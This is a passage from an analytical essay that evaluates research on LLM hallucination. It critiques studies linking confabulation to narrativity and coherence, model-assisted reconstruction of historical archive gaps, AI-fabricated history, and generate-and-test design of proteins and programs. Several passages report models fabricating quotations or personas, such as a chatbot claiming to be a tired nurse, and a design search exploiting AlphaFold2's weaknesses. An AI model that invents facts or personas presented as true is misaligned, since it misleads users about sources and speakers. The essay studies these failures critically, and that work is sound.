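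Pooling the datasets weakened Sui and colleagues' case. Hallucinated replies make up a high proportion of FaithDial and half of HaluEval, but FaithDial's narrativity scores are lower overall. Combining the two therefore hides much of the difference in narrativity between FaithDial's hallucinated replies and its other replies. Judging by the means and spreads, the odds of hallucination in FaithDial alone would rise by roughly two-thirds for each 0.18 increase in narrativity, a stronger association than the pooled regression shows.

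### What the labels measured

The likeliest explanation has little to do with language models, because people wrote every one of the FaithDial replies.

In one conversation that Dziri and colleagues reproduce, someone terrified of sharks asks the wizard, "Do you surf?" The wizard, who has a Wikipedia sentence describing surfing, replies that they absolutely love to surf and find it exhilarating. The annotators labelled this a partial hallucination because the Wikipedia sentence has no information about the wizard's hobbies. The reply may still have been true, though some wizards did make up a persona.

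In their study of where hallucinations come from, Dziri and colleagues explicitly count a reply as hallucinated if it can't be verified from the source, even when it is true. This includes personal opinions, experiences and feelings, because the label measures faithfulness to the source rather than factual accuracy. Such personal disclosures made up more than half of the hallucinations in each of the three sets of human conversations they examined.

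A story classifier would also be expected to pick up personal disclosures. Antoniak and colleagues found that the stories in their data had many more past-tense verbs than the other texts, by 1.74 standard deviations, and many more uses of words like "I" and "my", by 1.05. A classifier trained on the same data could easily learn these signs, and would then score somebody talking about their own life higher than somebody paraphrasing an encyclopedia, whether or not what they say is true.

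Sui and colleagues also compared the hallucinated FaithDial replies with the workers' rewritten versions, and found that the originals generally had higher narrativity. This comparison is better because it keeps the topic the same. But the workers had to write as a bot with no life of its own, which removed personal experience and was bound to lower the score. For example, the surfing enthusiast became a virtual assistant that cannot surf, expresses sympathy about the sharks and explains where on a wave surfers ride.

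The truthful originals in FaithDial are an unusual group as well. Dziri and colleagues told workers to rewrite three kinds of reply: hallucinated ones, generic ones such as "That's nice", and uncooperative ones, which stick to the source but don't fit the conversation. Sui and colleagues used only originals that workers had rewritten, and counted the 2,852 without a hallucination label as truthful. Going by the percentages Dziri and colleagues report, around two-thirds of these could be generic or uncooperative. "That's nice" gets a low narrativity score because it has almost no content. A fairer test would have used the faithful replies that workers left unchanged.

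BEGIN does include text from language models. Models trained on the Wizard of Wikipedia conversations pick up the wizards' habit of talking about themselves, and Dziri and colleagues found that some do it more than people. When they trained GPT-2 on these conversations, 81% of its replies were at least partly hallucinated, compared with 62% of the human replies. In an example from the FaithDial researchers, another model was asked whether it had considered becoming a paramedic, and it replied that it was a nurse, worked in a hospital and found it tiring. This fits Sui and colleagues' description well, since the model had no job to talk about and so produced a small, quite believable life story.

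The comparison is still uneven, because the three models in BEGIN don't contribute equally to the hallucinated and truthful replies. CTRL's training steers it away from personal pronouns, and it produced far more faithful replies than GPT-2, many of them by copying chunks of the source. Some of the gap between hallucinated and truthful replies may therefore come from differences between GPT-2 and CTRL.

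*HaluEval* has the opposite problem because its false replies are deliberate. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) instructed ChatGPT to write plausible but wrong replies, then had it select the most plausible. The truthful replies came from an existing set of conversations collected from online workers, so the true and false replies also differ in who wrote them. A falsehood that a model writes on request may not resemble one it produces when it doesn't know the answer.

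HaluEval is the most informative of the three, though, for testing whether falsehood itself makes text more like a story. Li and colleagues think that models have trouble spotting its false replies because those replies closely resemble the true ones and differ only in the key facts. If falsehood itself had this effect, false replies should still be more story-like than true ones when the two are otherwise similar, but in HaluEval the difference shrinks to 0.11 standard deviations.

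HaluEval also includes 5,000 ordinary ChatGPT responses to users' requests, which Sui and colleagues did not use. Human annotators found unsupported or false content in 19.5% of these responses. Comparing that 19.5% with the rest would come much closer to testing the claim, since the same model wrote all of them and nobody had asked it to invent anything.

The classifier may also be unreliable on text this short. Antoniak and colleagues' examples were 100 to 500 tokens long, while replies in FaithDial average about 20, which leaves little room for a sequence of events. Sui and colleagues checked some of the classifier's output by hand and were satisfied. Still, the average score in every group is between 0.5 and 0.7. A score in that range can mean either that a reply is somewhat like a story or that the classification is uncertain.

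### From narrativity to coherence

To measure coherence in the second step, Sui and colleagues used DEAM (Ghazarian, Wen and colleagues, 2022), a classifier trained to tell original conversations from deliberately damaged ones. The damage is done by software that turns sentences into a diagram of their meaning, alters the diagram, and turns the result back into sentences. The changes can make a speaker contradict an earlier remark, mix up who a pronoun refers to, or swap in a word that doesn't belong. They can also remove questions and details, which makes a speaker seem less engaged. The coherence score is the probability the classifier gives that a conversation is original.

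Sui and colleagues found that replies with higher narrativity, meaning those that read more like stories, tended to be more coherent, but the relationship was weak. Their beta regression, a method for outcomes between 0 and 1, gave a coefficient of 0.372. In the usual form of this regression, raising narrativity from 0.50 to 0.68 raises expected coherence from about 0.650 to 0.665. The pseudo R-squared, a rough measure of the share of variation in coherence that the regression accounts for, was 0.004, so narrativity is almost no help in predicting how coherent a reply is.

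Even this small effect could partly come from the way DEAM works. Ghazarian and colleagues created bad examples by removing detail and questions, so the program may give higher scores to chatty, detailed replies. Their good examples came from two sets of human conversations, PersonaChat and TopicalChat. In PersonaChat, participants played characters that the researchers had assigned. In TopicalChat, Dziri and colleagues found that 64% of replies were at least partly hallucinated by their definition. The conversations DEAM was trained to treat as coherent therefore often included statements that no source supported.

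The regression also doesn't test the most important claim, made in Sui and colleagues' abstract, that hallucinated outputs show greater coherence "relative to veridical outputs". It relates coherence to narrativity and has no variable for whether a reply is hallucinated. It covers 65,287 replies, 21,445 more than the earlier regression, and the extra replies are probably the rewritten versions from FaithDial. So the researchers seem to have had coherence scores for both hallucinated and faithful replies, and could have compared the averages directly.

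The missing comparison can't be worked out from the other two results. Suppose tall people are slightly more likely to play basketball, and basketball players are very slightly more likely to own a dog. It doesn't follow that tall people are more likely to own a dog. With associations as weak as these, hallucinated replies could be more coherent than truthful ones, less coherent, or about the same.

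In one study, human judges rated replies from a model that hallucinated less as more cooperative and more engaging. Dziri and colleagues trained T5 once on the original Wizard of Wikipedia conversations and once on the rewritten ones. Judges found hallucinations in 56% of the first version's replies and 23% of the second's. On a scale from 1 to 4, the average score for cooperativeness, which includes coherence with what came before, was 2.97 for the first version and 3.63 for the second. The average scores for how engaging the replies were rose from 1.72 to 2.33.

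This is some evidence against the view that removing confabulation would also remove something essential to conversation. It isn't conclusive, because the judges gave these scores only to replies they had already found faithful, so they never compared a faithful reply with a hallucinated one. The advantage also didn't carry over completely, since on TopicalChat a T5 model trained on the rewrites was less cooperative and less engaging than one trained on TopicalChat itself.

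Sui and colleagues also claim that the pattern in their data closely resembles the human urge to tell stories. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) makes a more direct comparison, using stories that people and recent language models wrote for the same sequences of film images. The human stories scored highest on overall coherence and were harder for a language model to predict word by word. The study did not examine hallucinations, but it suggests that models put stories together differently from people even when storytelling is the whole task.

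### Who gets the benefit

Sui and colleagues qualify some of their claims. They don't claim that narrativity causes coherence, and they call the work a preliminary exploration that needs better methods for modelling stories and more human evaluation. They also acknowledge that the benefits they describe come from communication between people. They planned to test with human participants whether anyone benefits from a chatbot's confabulations.

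They do not seem to have published that test since. The same group's later study, *Critical Confabulation* (2025), instead examines whether models can reconstruct missing events in historical archives. There is therefore no direct evidence for the last step of the argument, that coherent stories benefit the reader.

The comparison with human confabulation doesn't fill the gap, because in the human examples the person confabulating benefits. Laura feels more capable when she says that she was at the office. The director protects her own confidence when she explains why she hired Tim, though her explanation harms Arya. As far as anybody knows, a chatbot that claims to be a tired nurse has no career or reputation to feel better about. The person asking it about paramedics gets a false impression of who is giving the advice.

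Bortolotti's condition about alternatives is also much harder for a model to meet. The shoppers who picked the stockings on the right could not observe why they did so, and Henry could not remember his wedding. A user who asks for the capital of Australia can look it up in seconds, and the model could say that it doesn't know. Confabulation looks most defensible where no better answer is available, as with Tolley's childhood. Even there, the reader would need to know that the answer was a guess.

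Sui and colleagues could fairly respond that the model doesn't have to benefit, because listeners gain from stories too. A doctor, for example, learns from a patient's story what an illness has been like for them. But this works because the patient is describing something that happened. The doctor would learn much less from a moving account of somebody else's illness.

*Auditing the Synthetic Memoir* (2026) shows the risk when a reader can't tell invention from fact. The study applies Sui and colleagues' term to an autobiography that a language model wrote about a real person. The researchers compared the text, scene by scene, with the documented record of that person's life and found unsupported scenes in 96.7% of the days it covered. The inventions were coherent, confident first-person narrative, as Sui and colleagues' theory predicts, but here that is a reason for alarm. The study cites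 earlier research in which chatbots amplified witnesses' false memories while interviewing them. A vivid invented scene could do the same to somebody reading about their own past.

Sui and colleagues proposed an experiment comparing confabulations that read like stories with factual replies that don't. Readers might well enjoy the confabulations more, but that could be only because of the storytelling. The experiment would need a third group of replies that are both true and told as stories. The person who asked about becoming a paramedic, for example, might have been just as interested in a real paramedic's account of a night shift.

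## The case for invention bounded by evidence: gaps in historical records

Ann Tolley's childhood is missing from the archives because nobody had a reason to write it down, but some gaps have uglier causes. Saidiya Hartman's essay *Venus in Two Acts* (2008) is about a girl who died on the slave ship *Recovery*. The captain, John Kimber, stood trial in 1792 for murdering her and another captive girl. The witnesses mostly discussed the other girl, whom Kimber had flogged for days, according to the ship's surgeon. All the trial preserved of Hartman's subject was the name her captors had given her, Venus, and a remark that she had the pox. The jury acquitted Kimber on both charges.

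According to Hartman, such gaps exist because the people who traded in captives also wrote the documents. They kept ledgers, ships' logs and overseers' journals, where an enslaved girl might appear as property, as a sexual conquest or, like Venus, as a legal problem. There is no surviving autobiography by a woman who lived through the Atlantic crossing as a captive. A historian who reads the surviving papers more closely will learn more about the captors' view of Venus, but little about what she thought of them.

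Hartman calls her response critical fabulation. In the study of narrative, a *fabula* is the series of events behind a story. A writer using Hartman's method starts from archival research, rearranges the events, retells them from several points of view, and imagines "what might have happened or might have been said". Hartman wants to unsettle the official account and describe the captives' lives as fully as she can.

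Hartman also sets strict limits on invention. The essay imagines the two girls as friends, one cradling the other as she dies. Hartman then rejects the scene, concluding that she had wanted to console herself and that the scene was at odds with the violence of a slave ship. Her method requires "narrative restraint", which she describes as a "refusal to fill in the gaps and provide closure". She denies that the method gives the enslaved a voice or recovers their lives, and worries that even in this essay she is making one more demand on Venus by requiring her life to be instructive.

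### Giving the work to language models

*Critical Confabulation*, by Sui, Duede, Long and So, adapts Hartman's method for language models. Its practical argument is that scholars must read a great deal in dense records to reconstruct a forgotten person's life faithfully, so they do this for few people. A model could search large archives for gaps and suggest several ways to fill each one, which scholars would then assess.

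The researchers want to use hallucinations to "fill-in-the-gap", which Hartman refuses to do. They do keep some of her other limits. Speculation must not pass for fact, and every reconstruction has to stay close to the surviving evidence. Their proposal is closer to ordinary historical inference than to Hartman's essay, in which the failure to reconstruct Venus is much of the point.

Nobody can check a guess about a real gap, so the researchers created artificial gaps. They used the Black Writing and Thought Collection, an archive of 20,686 documents from the early 1700s onwards that includes letters, speeches, interviews and trial transcripts. Much of the archive had appeared in print, but a sizeable part had never circulated widely.

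A model that had read these documents in training could remember the answers. To guard against this, the researchers focused on OLMo-2, a family of models whose training text is public. They searched that text for every sentence of every document and discarded documents with at least 100 matches, about a fifth of the collection. As a check, they had OLMo-2 continue 500 discarded documents and 500 of those they kept. Its continuations were slightly closer to the originals for the discarded documents (an average similarity of 0.301, compared with 0.278 for the others), as one would expect if it remembered some of them.

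The audit is less strict than it sounds. Each match is one sentence found in one training text, so an 80-sentence interview could appear word for word in a training text and still pass, unless its sentences also appeared in other training texts. The documents that passed average about 1,900 tokens and those that failed about 6,700, so length may partly explain which ones passed.

As a further safeguard, the researchers looked for people who appeared in at least three of the remaining documents, but no more than 50 times in all, and whose names occurred fewer than 100 times in OLMo-2's training text. After removing those the documents mentioned only in passing, they had 156 "hidden figures".

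OpenAI's o3 model then read the documents about each person and wrote a timeline, typically of six events described in one sentence each. Three experts in African American studies checked 30 of the timelines. They judged 98.3% of the event summaries correct, but found that only two-thirds of the timelines included the person's most significant events.

In the test itself, the researchers replaced one event with a placeholder and told a model roughly when it had happened. The model had to supply the missing sentence. Another program, story-emb, turned the guess and the original into vectors, or lists of numbers, that represent what happens in each. The researchers compared the two vectors, a and b, by cosine similarity,

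cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|),

which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. They counted a guess as correct if the result was at least 0.7313.

That cut-off is based on the judgments of one history undergraduate, who read OLMo-2's guesses for 30 of the people and marked each as similar to the original event or different from it. The researchers chose the value that best reproduced those marks. It scored 0.805 on macro-F1, a measure that gives the two labels equal weight and where 1 is perfect agreement. That score is probably slightly too high, because the researchers calculated it on the same labels they used to choose the cut-off. With only one annotator, there is also no way to tell whether another historian would have drawn the line elsewhere. The student complained that a yes-or-no label was too harsh on guesses that were largely right but wrong in one critical detail.

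### A worked example

Suppose that Tolley's records yield this timeline.

1. 1821: A Norwich curate baptises Ann Tolley.
2. 1841: Tolley marries a carter.
3. 1843: (missing)
4. 1845: Tolley hires an assistant for her draper's shop.
5. 1854: Tolley sells the shop.

The hidden sentence, taken from the first page of Tolley's account books, is "Tolley buys a retiring widow's stock and takes over her shop." One model guesses that Tolley opened a draper's shop in Norwich. If the guess's similarity to the hidden sentence is 0.81, it counts as correct, although it leaves out the widow. Another model guesses that Tolley lost her first child to a fever. That fits the other four entries and may have happened, but no document mentions it. If its similarity is 0.52, it counts as wrong.

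The test could not include the sentence about Tolley keeping her father's accounts at age nine, because there is no document to compare it with. That gap is also why a historian might want a model's help.

### What the models got right

OpenAI's GPT-5-chat scored highest of the eighteen models in the published results, reaching 59.7% with its most favourable prompt and the event's type as a hint. Most models stayed below 50%. All of them date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may well do better. GPT-5-chat's training data is secret, so nobody can rule out that it was trained on some of the documents. However, the researchers found that OLMo-2 performed about as well as comparable models they could not audit, so there is no clear sign that memorisation helped the others.

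Averaged over all the models, guesses were most accurate for roles, such as jobs and appointments (44.8%), and least accurate for what the researchers call cognitive events, such as a change of opinion (24.9%). A job can often be inferred from what somebody did before and after it, but an opinion is harder to infer. Unfortunately, Hartman most wants to know things like what Venus thought.

The models also tended to fail on the same events. At least ten models guessed wrong on 59.1% of the events, so a historian who consulted several models would not get independent guesses. Real gaps are probably even harder to fill, since records rarely lose exactly one event. When the researchers hid two or three neighbouring events, OLMo-2's guesses were less similar to the originals.

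The researchers tried six additions to the basic prompt to see whether encouraging hallucination would help. The averages below are calculated from their scores for the eighteen models.

| Prompt | What it adds | Average accuracy | With the event's type as a hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Nothing | 40.4% | 44.5% |
| Confabulation | The group's 2024 definition of confabulation, as an instruction | 40.7% | 43.8% |
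| Null-shot | An instruction to use a named document that the model does not receive | 42.0% | 45.1% |
| Eccentric | The role of an important historian who makes bold inferences | 36.8% | 37.4% |
| LLM Discussion | The role of a historian and storyteller who answers creatively | 41.8% | 42.5% |
| HaluEval | An instruction to write a plausible but incorrect answer | 24.1% | 28.0% |
| Human-oriented | A request for something clever, humorous or original | 40.1% | 44.1% |

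The average scores in *Critical Confabulation* don't support its conclusion that prompts which explicitly steer models towards hallucination "reliably improve" performance. Without the hint, no prompt beats the basic one by even two points, and with the hint, only the null-shot prompt beats it. The null-shot prompt also gives the model the title, collection and year of a source document, so its small advantage may come from the extra evidence. Two models produced unreadable output with the eccentric prompt, which lowered its average, but leaving them out does not raise it above the basic prompt when the models have the hint. The creative prompts did help GPT-5-chat, which went from 51.0% to over 57% with either historian's role.

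The HaluEval prompt is the most revealing because it is an explicit request for something false. It lowered GPT-5-chat's score from 51.0% to 35.9%, and one small Qwen model's from 47.1% to 11.4%. Phi-4 often refused to answer. Apart from refusals, the drop makes sense, because a model that follows the instruction should avoid the most likely event, which is also the best guess at what the documents contain.

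### Plausible inference or useful falsehood

A guess scores well in this experiment if it is close to an event that the sources record. The results therefore measure how well models infer what probably happened, a useful skill that historians also use. They provide no evidence that falsehoods are valuable, because the experiment gives no credit for an illuminating guess that fails to match the record.

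The researchers follow Hartman in objecting to treating what survives in an archive as a proxy for the truth, but their test has to do this because the masked events are ones that somebody wrote down and somebody else kept. If people left other events out because they were shameful, illegal or beneath notice, those events may be quite unlike the ones in the test. Still, it is hard to think of another way to check the guesses.

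Defenders can reply that a historian doesn't need a single correct answer. The historian who asked how Tolley learned bookkeeping wanted ten possibilities, and a list that included the right one would be useful even if the other nine were wrong. The researchers want to generate multiple possibilities, but they asked each model for one sentence and normally took its most probable wording. They also tried raising the temperature, which makes a model choose less probable words more often. Accuracy fell by an average of 2.3 points at the highest setting and by less than a point at the lower ones. Variety therefore seems to reduce accuracy only slightly, but the study did not test whether ten guesses would include the right event more often than one. A human baseline would also help, by showing whether 59.7% is better or worse than a historian would manage with the same timeline.

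### Historians' objections

The historians who have written about language models in 2026 are mostly concerned with ordinary chatbots, but several of their objections apply here.

Sand (2026), in *AI Is an Anti-Primary Source Machine*, describes the diary of Setsuko S., a Japanese schoolgirl who spent the later part of the Second World War in the countryside. In August 1944 she wrote about the battle of Saipan after reading a newspaper report of mass suicides there, and hoped to be no weaker than the women who had died. Her family printed the diary privately, and Sand's translation is not online. When Sand asked three chatbots what Setsuko had written about Saipan, DeepSeek replied that it had no information about such a diary, and ChatGPT made up quotations. Gemini described Setsuko as a typist on the island who went from pride to disillusionment, and gave her diary an opening line from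 a soldier's diary that popular accounts often quote.

Gemini's story is plausible but misses what makes the real diary interesting. Setsuko was never on Saipan, and her entry is valuable because it shows how a patriotic girl far from the fighting absorbed propaganda. Sand thinks chatbots flatten the past because they draw on the most popular sources. This was a quick test of one diary, and the chatbots had no evidence to constrain them. A timeline that placed Setsuko in the countryside would have prevented the worst error, but it would not have shown what she felt.

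In *The Presence of Absence*, Waddington (2026) points out that training data is an archive, because people decided what to record and digitise. Waddington asked four leading models about forest management, and all four omitted Indigenous practices, which mainstream scholarship documents well. A newer model did the same nine months later. In a project at NULab, a research centre at Northeastern University, ChatGPT failed to identify most of twenty enslaved people from New England. Models therefore have the least information about the people critical confabulation is supposed to help, and are most likely to fill the gaps in those people's records with somebody else's story.

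Polay, Farr and Jack (2026) are closer to Hartman in *The Archive is Not a Toy*. They criticise talkie, a chatbot built from texts published before 1931, and argue that "absence in the record is itself evidence", because archives preserve what powerful people chose to keep. Filling a gap with a smooth sentence hides that choice. They want developers to publish their training data and to design such models with historians and archivists.

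Another defence of hallucination avoids claims about individual people. In *TimeCapsule*, Grigorian and Yaghoobian (2026) trained a small model only on texts from 1800 to 1875 and prompted it with later inventions. Given "computer", it described an enlarged, diseased lung. Grigorian and Yaghoobian see a path from computing to vital statistics to disease, and take such answers as clues to how Victorians connected ideas. The interpretation is appealing, but the researchers supplied the path themselves, and a small model could have produced the same text simply by drifting off topic.

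Research can fill some gaps without invention. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra recently took twenty minutes to identify the unknown artist of an 1808 sketchbook of colonial Canada, according to Múlt-kor's *A történetírás jövőjét is kétségessé teheti a mesterséges intelligencia* (2026). A footnote in a 2014 dissertation led the model to a viscount's journals, and the historian Mark Humphries confirmed the answer from archival sources. Humphries argues in *The Implications of Fast History* (2026) that the newest systems can increasingly carry out such research from start to finish. A model with access to archives should therefore search before it guesses. Searching could help with Tolley, whose father may appear in an uncatalogued parish book, but no search will find what the two girls on the *Recovery* said to each other.

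### Marking what is invented

Invented stories about slavery already circulate as history. Thompson's *Made-Up Story About Eleanor Whitmore 'Given to the Strongest Slave' Josiah Freeman* (2026) traces a tale about a Virginia colonel, his disabled daughter and a seven-foot enslaved man to a YouTube video from November 2025. None of it happened, but the tale has AI-generated pictures and details that look like documentation. Scalawag (2026) complains that such stories spread while few people know about real events like the "slave stampedes", in which large groups escaped together, sometimes armed. The OECD's *AI-Generated Videos Sexualizing Slavery in Brazil Spark Outrage and Harm* (2026) reports that more than 150 YouTube channels have posted AI videos that romanticise slavery in Brazil.

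Malay Mail's *'Fantasy-land Auschwitz'* (2025) describes a Facebook post about the death in Auschwitz of Hannelore Kaufmann, a thirteen-year-old from Berlin who never existed. A spokesman for the Auschwitz museum, quoted by NDTV, called this falsifying history and warned that somebody could use fake victims to claim that the whole Holocaust was made up.

These stories are clickbait, made with no attempt to stay within the evidence, so they don't show that careful reconstructions would do the same damage. But they do show that readers are poorly placed to notice invention. Greene (2026), in *AI Accounts Are Inventing Fake Black History and Teaching It to Millions*, observes that the accounts promise a lost story to viewers who learned almost nothing about Black history at school. When missing records give a scholar reason to imagine a life, readers also have nothing to check it against.

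Readers can't rely on style to identify invented text either. Grigorian and Yaghoobian gave two literary scholars ten genuine Victorian passages and ten from their model. The scholars attributed the genuine passages to a machine 45% of the time. One rejected an excerpt from Dickens because "brick-and-mortar" sounded like a phrase from the 1990s. Two people are too few for a reliable percentage, but it seems unwise to count on experts to sort real documents from invented ones later.

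The obvious safeguard is to record provenance, meaning where each statement came from. *Critical Confabulation* does this only for the real events. When o3 extracted them, it had to give the source document, a short quotation, a confidence rating and a note of any conflict between sources. The reconstructed events have no comparable record, and two of the prompts even told the models to "commit confidently" to their inferences. The researchers leave provenance tracking to future work.

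A proper record for the sentence about Tolley's father would state that no document supports it, that the idea came from her tidy account books, and which model and prompt produced it. It would also list the charity school and the uncle in trade as alternatives, and name evidence that could settle the question, such as a parish register her father had signed with a cross.

A separate note warning that a sentence is speculative is easy to lose when somebody copies the sentence into a family history or a video script. Hartman puts the warning in the sentence itself. In her scene, Venus "could have beheld her dying friend", so anybody who quotes the line accurately also quotes the doubt. A model could likewise write that Tolley "may have kept her father's accounts".

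## The case for fabrication followed by testing: proteins, drugs, programs and search

Nobody can check a model's guesses about Ann Tolley's childhood, so the defence of such guesses depends on warning the reader. But if a model proposes a molecule that nobody has ever made, a chemist can make it and see what it does. Some researchers therefore argue that an unsupported proposal can be worth having even if it is probably wrong, provided that a later step rejects the bad proposals.

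On this view, false statements have no value in themselves. They are by-products of a process that also produces something good, and that process may or may not be worth running.

### Valuable hallucinations

Chen and Wang (2025), in *Valuable Hallucinations*, tried to define which unsupported content is worth keeping. They call a hallucination valuable if it is a "realizable non-realistic proposition", meaning that it isn't true now but somebody could make it true. One of their examples is a set of drawings for a building that does not exist but could be built.

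Defining valuable content as anything unreal but realizable includes too much. A forty-foot concrete teaspoon would qualify, since it doesn't exist and could be built. Chen and Wang would use human feedback to judge value, but then what counts as valuable depends mostly on the feedback rather than the definition.

The definition also leaves out a lot of science, because it suits inventions better than discoveries. People can construct a building, but they can't make a certain drug block a certain protein. An experiment can only show whether it does. The sentence about Tolley keeping her father's accounts doesn't meet the definition either, since nobody can now make it have happened.

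Chen and Wang's worked example is also odd. They made up the term "CCCC formulas" and asked the model ChatGLM to explain it. ChatGLM replied that the letters typically stand for "Concentration, Composition, Cross-Interaction, and Curvature", and described how chemists use the formulas to predict the behaviour of liquid mixtures. Chen and Wang count this reply as valuable because it might inspire new ideas, but they concede that it contains no new theorem and mostly renames existing methods. That makes it hard to say what realizing the idea would involve. They also saw no apparent theoretical errors in the reply, but it would mislead a student who trusted it, because the term is made up and the equation given for a real method, the NRTL model, is not the standard one.

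Chen and Wang also tested the model Qwen2.5 on 450 questions designed to provoke hallucinations. Asking the model to explain its reasoning, state its confidence and cite relevant information cut the hallucinated answers from 124 to 101. They report that the valuable share of hallucinations rose from 6.45% to 7.92%. The prompt worked well for reducing error, but the number of valuable hallucinations stayed at eight, and their share rose only because there were fewer worthless ones.

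### The arithmetic of generating and testing

Suppose a model makes 1,000 proposals, of which 10 are good. Someone who picks one at random will be wrong 99% of the time. If a test passes 9 of the 10 good proposals, its usefulness depends heavily on how many of the 990 bad ones it also passes.

For N proposals, the expected net gain is

N × [psB − (1 − p)fH − c],

where p is the share of proposals that are good, s the share of good ones that pass, f the share of bad ones that pass, B the benefit from a good proposal, H the harm from acting on a bad one, and c the cost of generating and testing one proposal. The table uses made-up values of $5,000 for B, $1,000 for H and $1.10 for c.

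| Share of bad proposals that pass | Good ones that pass | Bad ones that pass | Chance that a passed proposal is good | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9 | 49.5 | 15% | −$5,600 |
| 1% | 9 | 9.9 | 48% | $34,000 |
| 0.1% | 9 | 1.0 | 90% | $42,910 |

A test that correctly rejects 95% of bad proposals still loses money here, because there are so many bad proposals.

The cost of a test matters as much as its accuracy. If the only test is a $100 laboratory experiment, testing all 1,000 proposals costs $100,000. Even if the experiment is always accurate, each good proposal costs $10,000, twice what it is worth. The usual remedy is to run a cheap filter before the expensive test. With the filter in the middle row, only about 19 proposals reach the laboratory, and the whole process costs about $3,000, or $330 for each good proposal.

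### Proteins

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Several programs can predict the shape from the chain. In *De novo protein design by deep network hallucination*, Anishchenko, Pellock and colleagues (2021) ran one of these programs, trRosetta, in reverse to find chains that would fold into shapes not specified in advance.

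They took the word "hallucination" from image software. Google's DeepDream starts with an arbitrary picture and keeps adjusting it until a network trained to recognise faces responds strongly, which produces a face that belongs to nobody. The protein version works like this:

1. Write a random chain of 100 amino acids and have trRosetta predict the distance between every pair. The predictions come out blurry, because a random chain hardly ever folds into a definite shape.
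2. Swap one randomly chosen amino acid for another and predict the distances again.
3. Score the result by how far the predicted distribution of distances, P, differs from a background distribution, Q, that reflects only the length of the chain and the positions along it. The score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ P ln(P/Q), which is high when the predictions are sharp.
4. Keep the swap if the score rises. If the score falls by an amount d, keep the swap with probability e^(−d/T), which lets the search back out of dead ends. T is a "temperature" that the program lowers over time, so that it accepts fewer and fewer bad swaps.
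5. Repeat. After about 20,000 steps, the predictions were usually at least as sharp as those for natural proteins.

The team generated 2,000 designs this way and had bacteria make 129 of them. Of these, 27 (21%) dissolved properly and gave spectra consistent with the predicted shape. This is a fairly loose check, because such spectra show only roughly how much of a protein is coiled or flat. The team also worked out the detailed structures of three designs, all of which closely matched the predictions. The sequences were unrelated to those of known natural proteins.

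Designs that a predictor rates highly can still fail in the lab. In *Hallucinating symmetric protein assemblies*, Wicky, Milles and colleagues (2022) later tried to design chains whose copies would fit together in a ring or other symmetrical arrangement. They used the newer predictor AlphaFold2 to guide the search and chose 150 designs that it rated highly. Hardly any were soluble when made in bacteria, and none had both the right number of copies and the right kind of spectrum. The researchers suspected that the search had found chains that exploited AlphaFold2's weaknesses.

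They kept the shapes but used a different program, ProteinMPNN, to design new chains for them. Of 96 redesigned proteins, bacteria made 71 in large amounts, and at least 21 had the right number of copies. A second predictor, RoseTTAFold2, gave low confidence scores to most of the original chains but high scores to almost all of the new ones, so using it earlier would have revealed the problem. In the calculation above, f can vary for the same test, rising towards 100% when a program searches for whatever will pass. A check that played no part in the search is much safer.

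Inventing new protein shapes was useful, but AlphaFold2's confident and mistaken prediction that the 150 designs would work was not. A designed chain of amino acids is not a claim about the world, so it is closer to licensed invention than to stating someone's birthday wrongly, and some scientists dislike calling it a hallucination.

Much of the later work has focused on binders, proteins that attach to a chosen target and might block a virus or a disease signal. According to *Design Trade-Offs between Target Binding and Self-Association*, success rates with older methods were generally below 1%, and for some targets below 0.01%, so laboratories had to screen huge numbers of designs. *Improving de novo protein binder design with deep learning* reports that filtering designs with AlphaFold2 or RoseTTAFold raised the rate nearly tenfold. In *One-shot Design of Functional Protein Binders with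 Bindcraft*, Pacesa, Nickel and Schellhaas (2025) returned to searching against AlphaFold2 and reached rates of 10% to 100%, depending on the target. A 2026 Princeton University lecture on the method, *One-shot design of functional protein binders with BindCraft*, gives the average as 46% and notes that the extra computing greatly reduces laboratory screening.

Language models can now run the design stage of this process. Shanehsazzadeh (2026), in *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude*, gave two Claude models a long set of instructions, a computing budget and the names of 16 target proteins. The models chose where on each target to bind, ran existing design programs (some based on hallucination, most not) and ranked 30 designs for each target. Two outside companies then made and tested the designs. One target clumped together and gave no usable results. Of the 1,320 designs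 for the other 15 targets, 354 (27%) bound.

The computational test, a score from structure-prediction programs, was useful but far from reliable. Across the three main campaigns, 49% of the top-ranked designs bound their targets, compared with 28% of all the designs. But none of the 90 designs for the bacterial protein MBP bound, although their scores were only slightly lower than those of the 90 designs for VEGF-A, 54 of which bound. The two companies' laboratory results also differed sometimes, matching for 89% of the designs that both measured.

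The study also shows what better proposals cost. The model Mythos Preview worked on 13 of the targets in two ways, producing 390 designs each time. When it handled all its targets in one session, it found 104 binders, and these 13 targets' share of the computing budget was about $46,000. When each target had its own session, it found 143 binders on a budget of $130,000. Computing therefore cost roughly $450 per binder in the first case and $910 in the second, and about $2,100 for each of the 39 extra binders. A laboratory whose experiments are expensive might still prefer separate sessions.

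Binding is only an early step towards a medicine, and researchers are still looking for better ways to choose which designs to test. *Predicting Experimental Success in De Novo Binder Design*, an analysis of 3,766 tested binders, found one score with 1.4 times the average precision of a commonly used alternative. However, *Beyond Structure and Affinity* concludes that most designs fail in the laboratory and that scores for structure and binding strength do not reliably predict which will succeed.

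### Programs and proofs

The same idea works well for computer programs, because a computer can often test them in seconds. FunSearch, a system from Google DeepMind, is the best-known early example. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues described it in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023). The user supplies a crude first program and an evaluator that scores each program's output. A language model reads some of the best programs so far and writes a new one. The evaluator runs the new program and discards it if it crashes, takes too long or gives an invalid result. Otherwise, FunSearch saves the program with its score for use in later prompts. A search may take around a million attempts.

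FunSearch improved a record for the cap set problem, which is to choose as many points as possible from a grid with three positions along each dimension without any three lying on a line. In eight dimensions, the largest known set had 496 points, and FunSearch found one with 512. This is easy to check because any two points have exactly one possible third point on their line, so a computer only needs to go through the 130,816 pairs and confirm that the third point is never in the set. It doesn't matter how many of the million programs were rubbish. Romera-Paredes and colleagues describe confabulation as an obstacle to scientific discovery, and they use the evaluator to guard against it.

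DeepMind's successor, which Novikov, Vũ and colleagues presented in *AlphaEvolve* (2025), edits longer programs. It found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best method, which dated from 1969. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026), Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues continued to train the model on its own scored attempts at a single problem, and improved on AlphaEvolve's result for a question Paul Erdős posed about overlapping sets.

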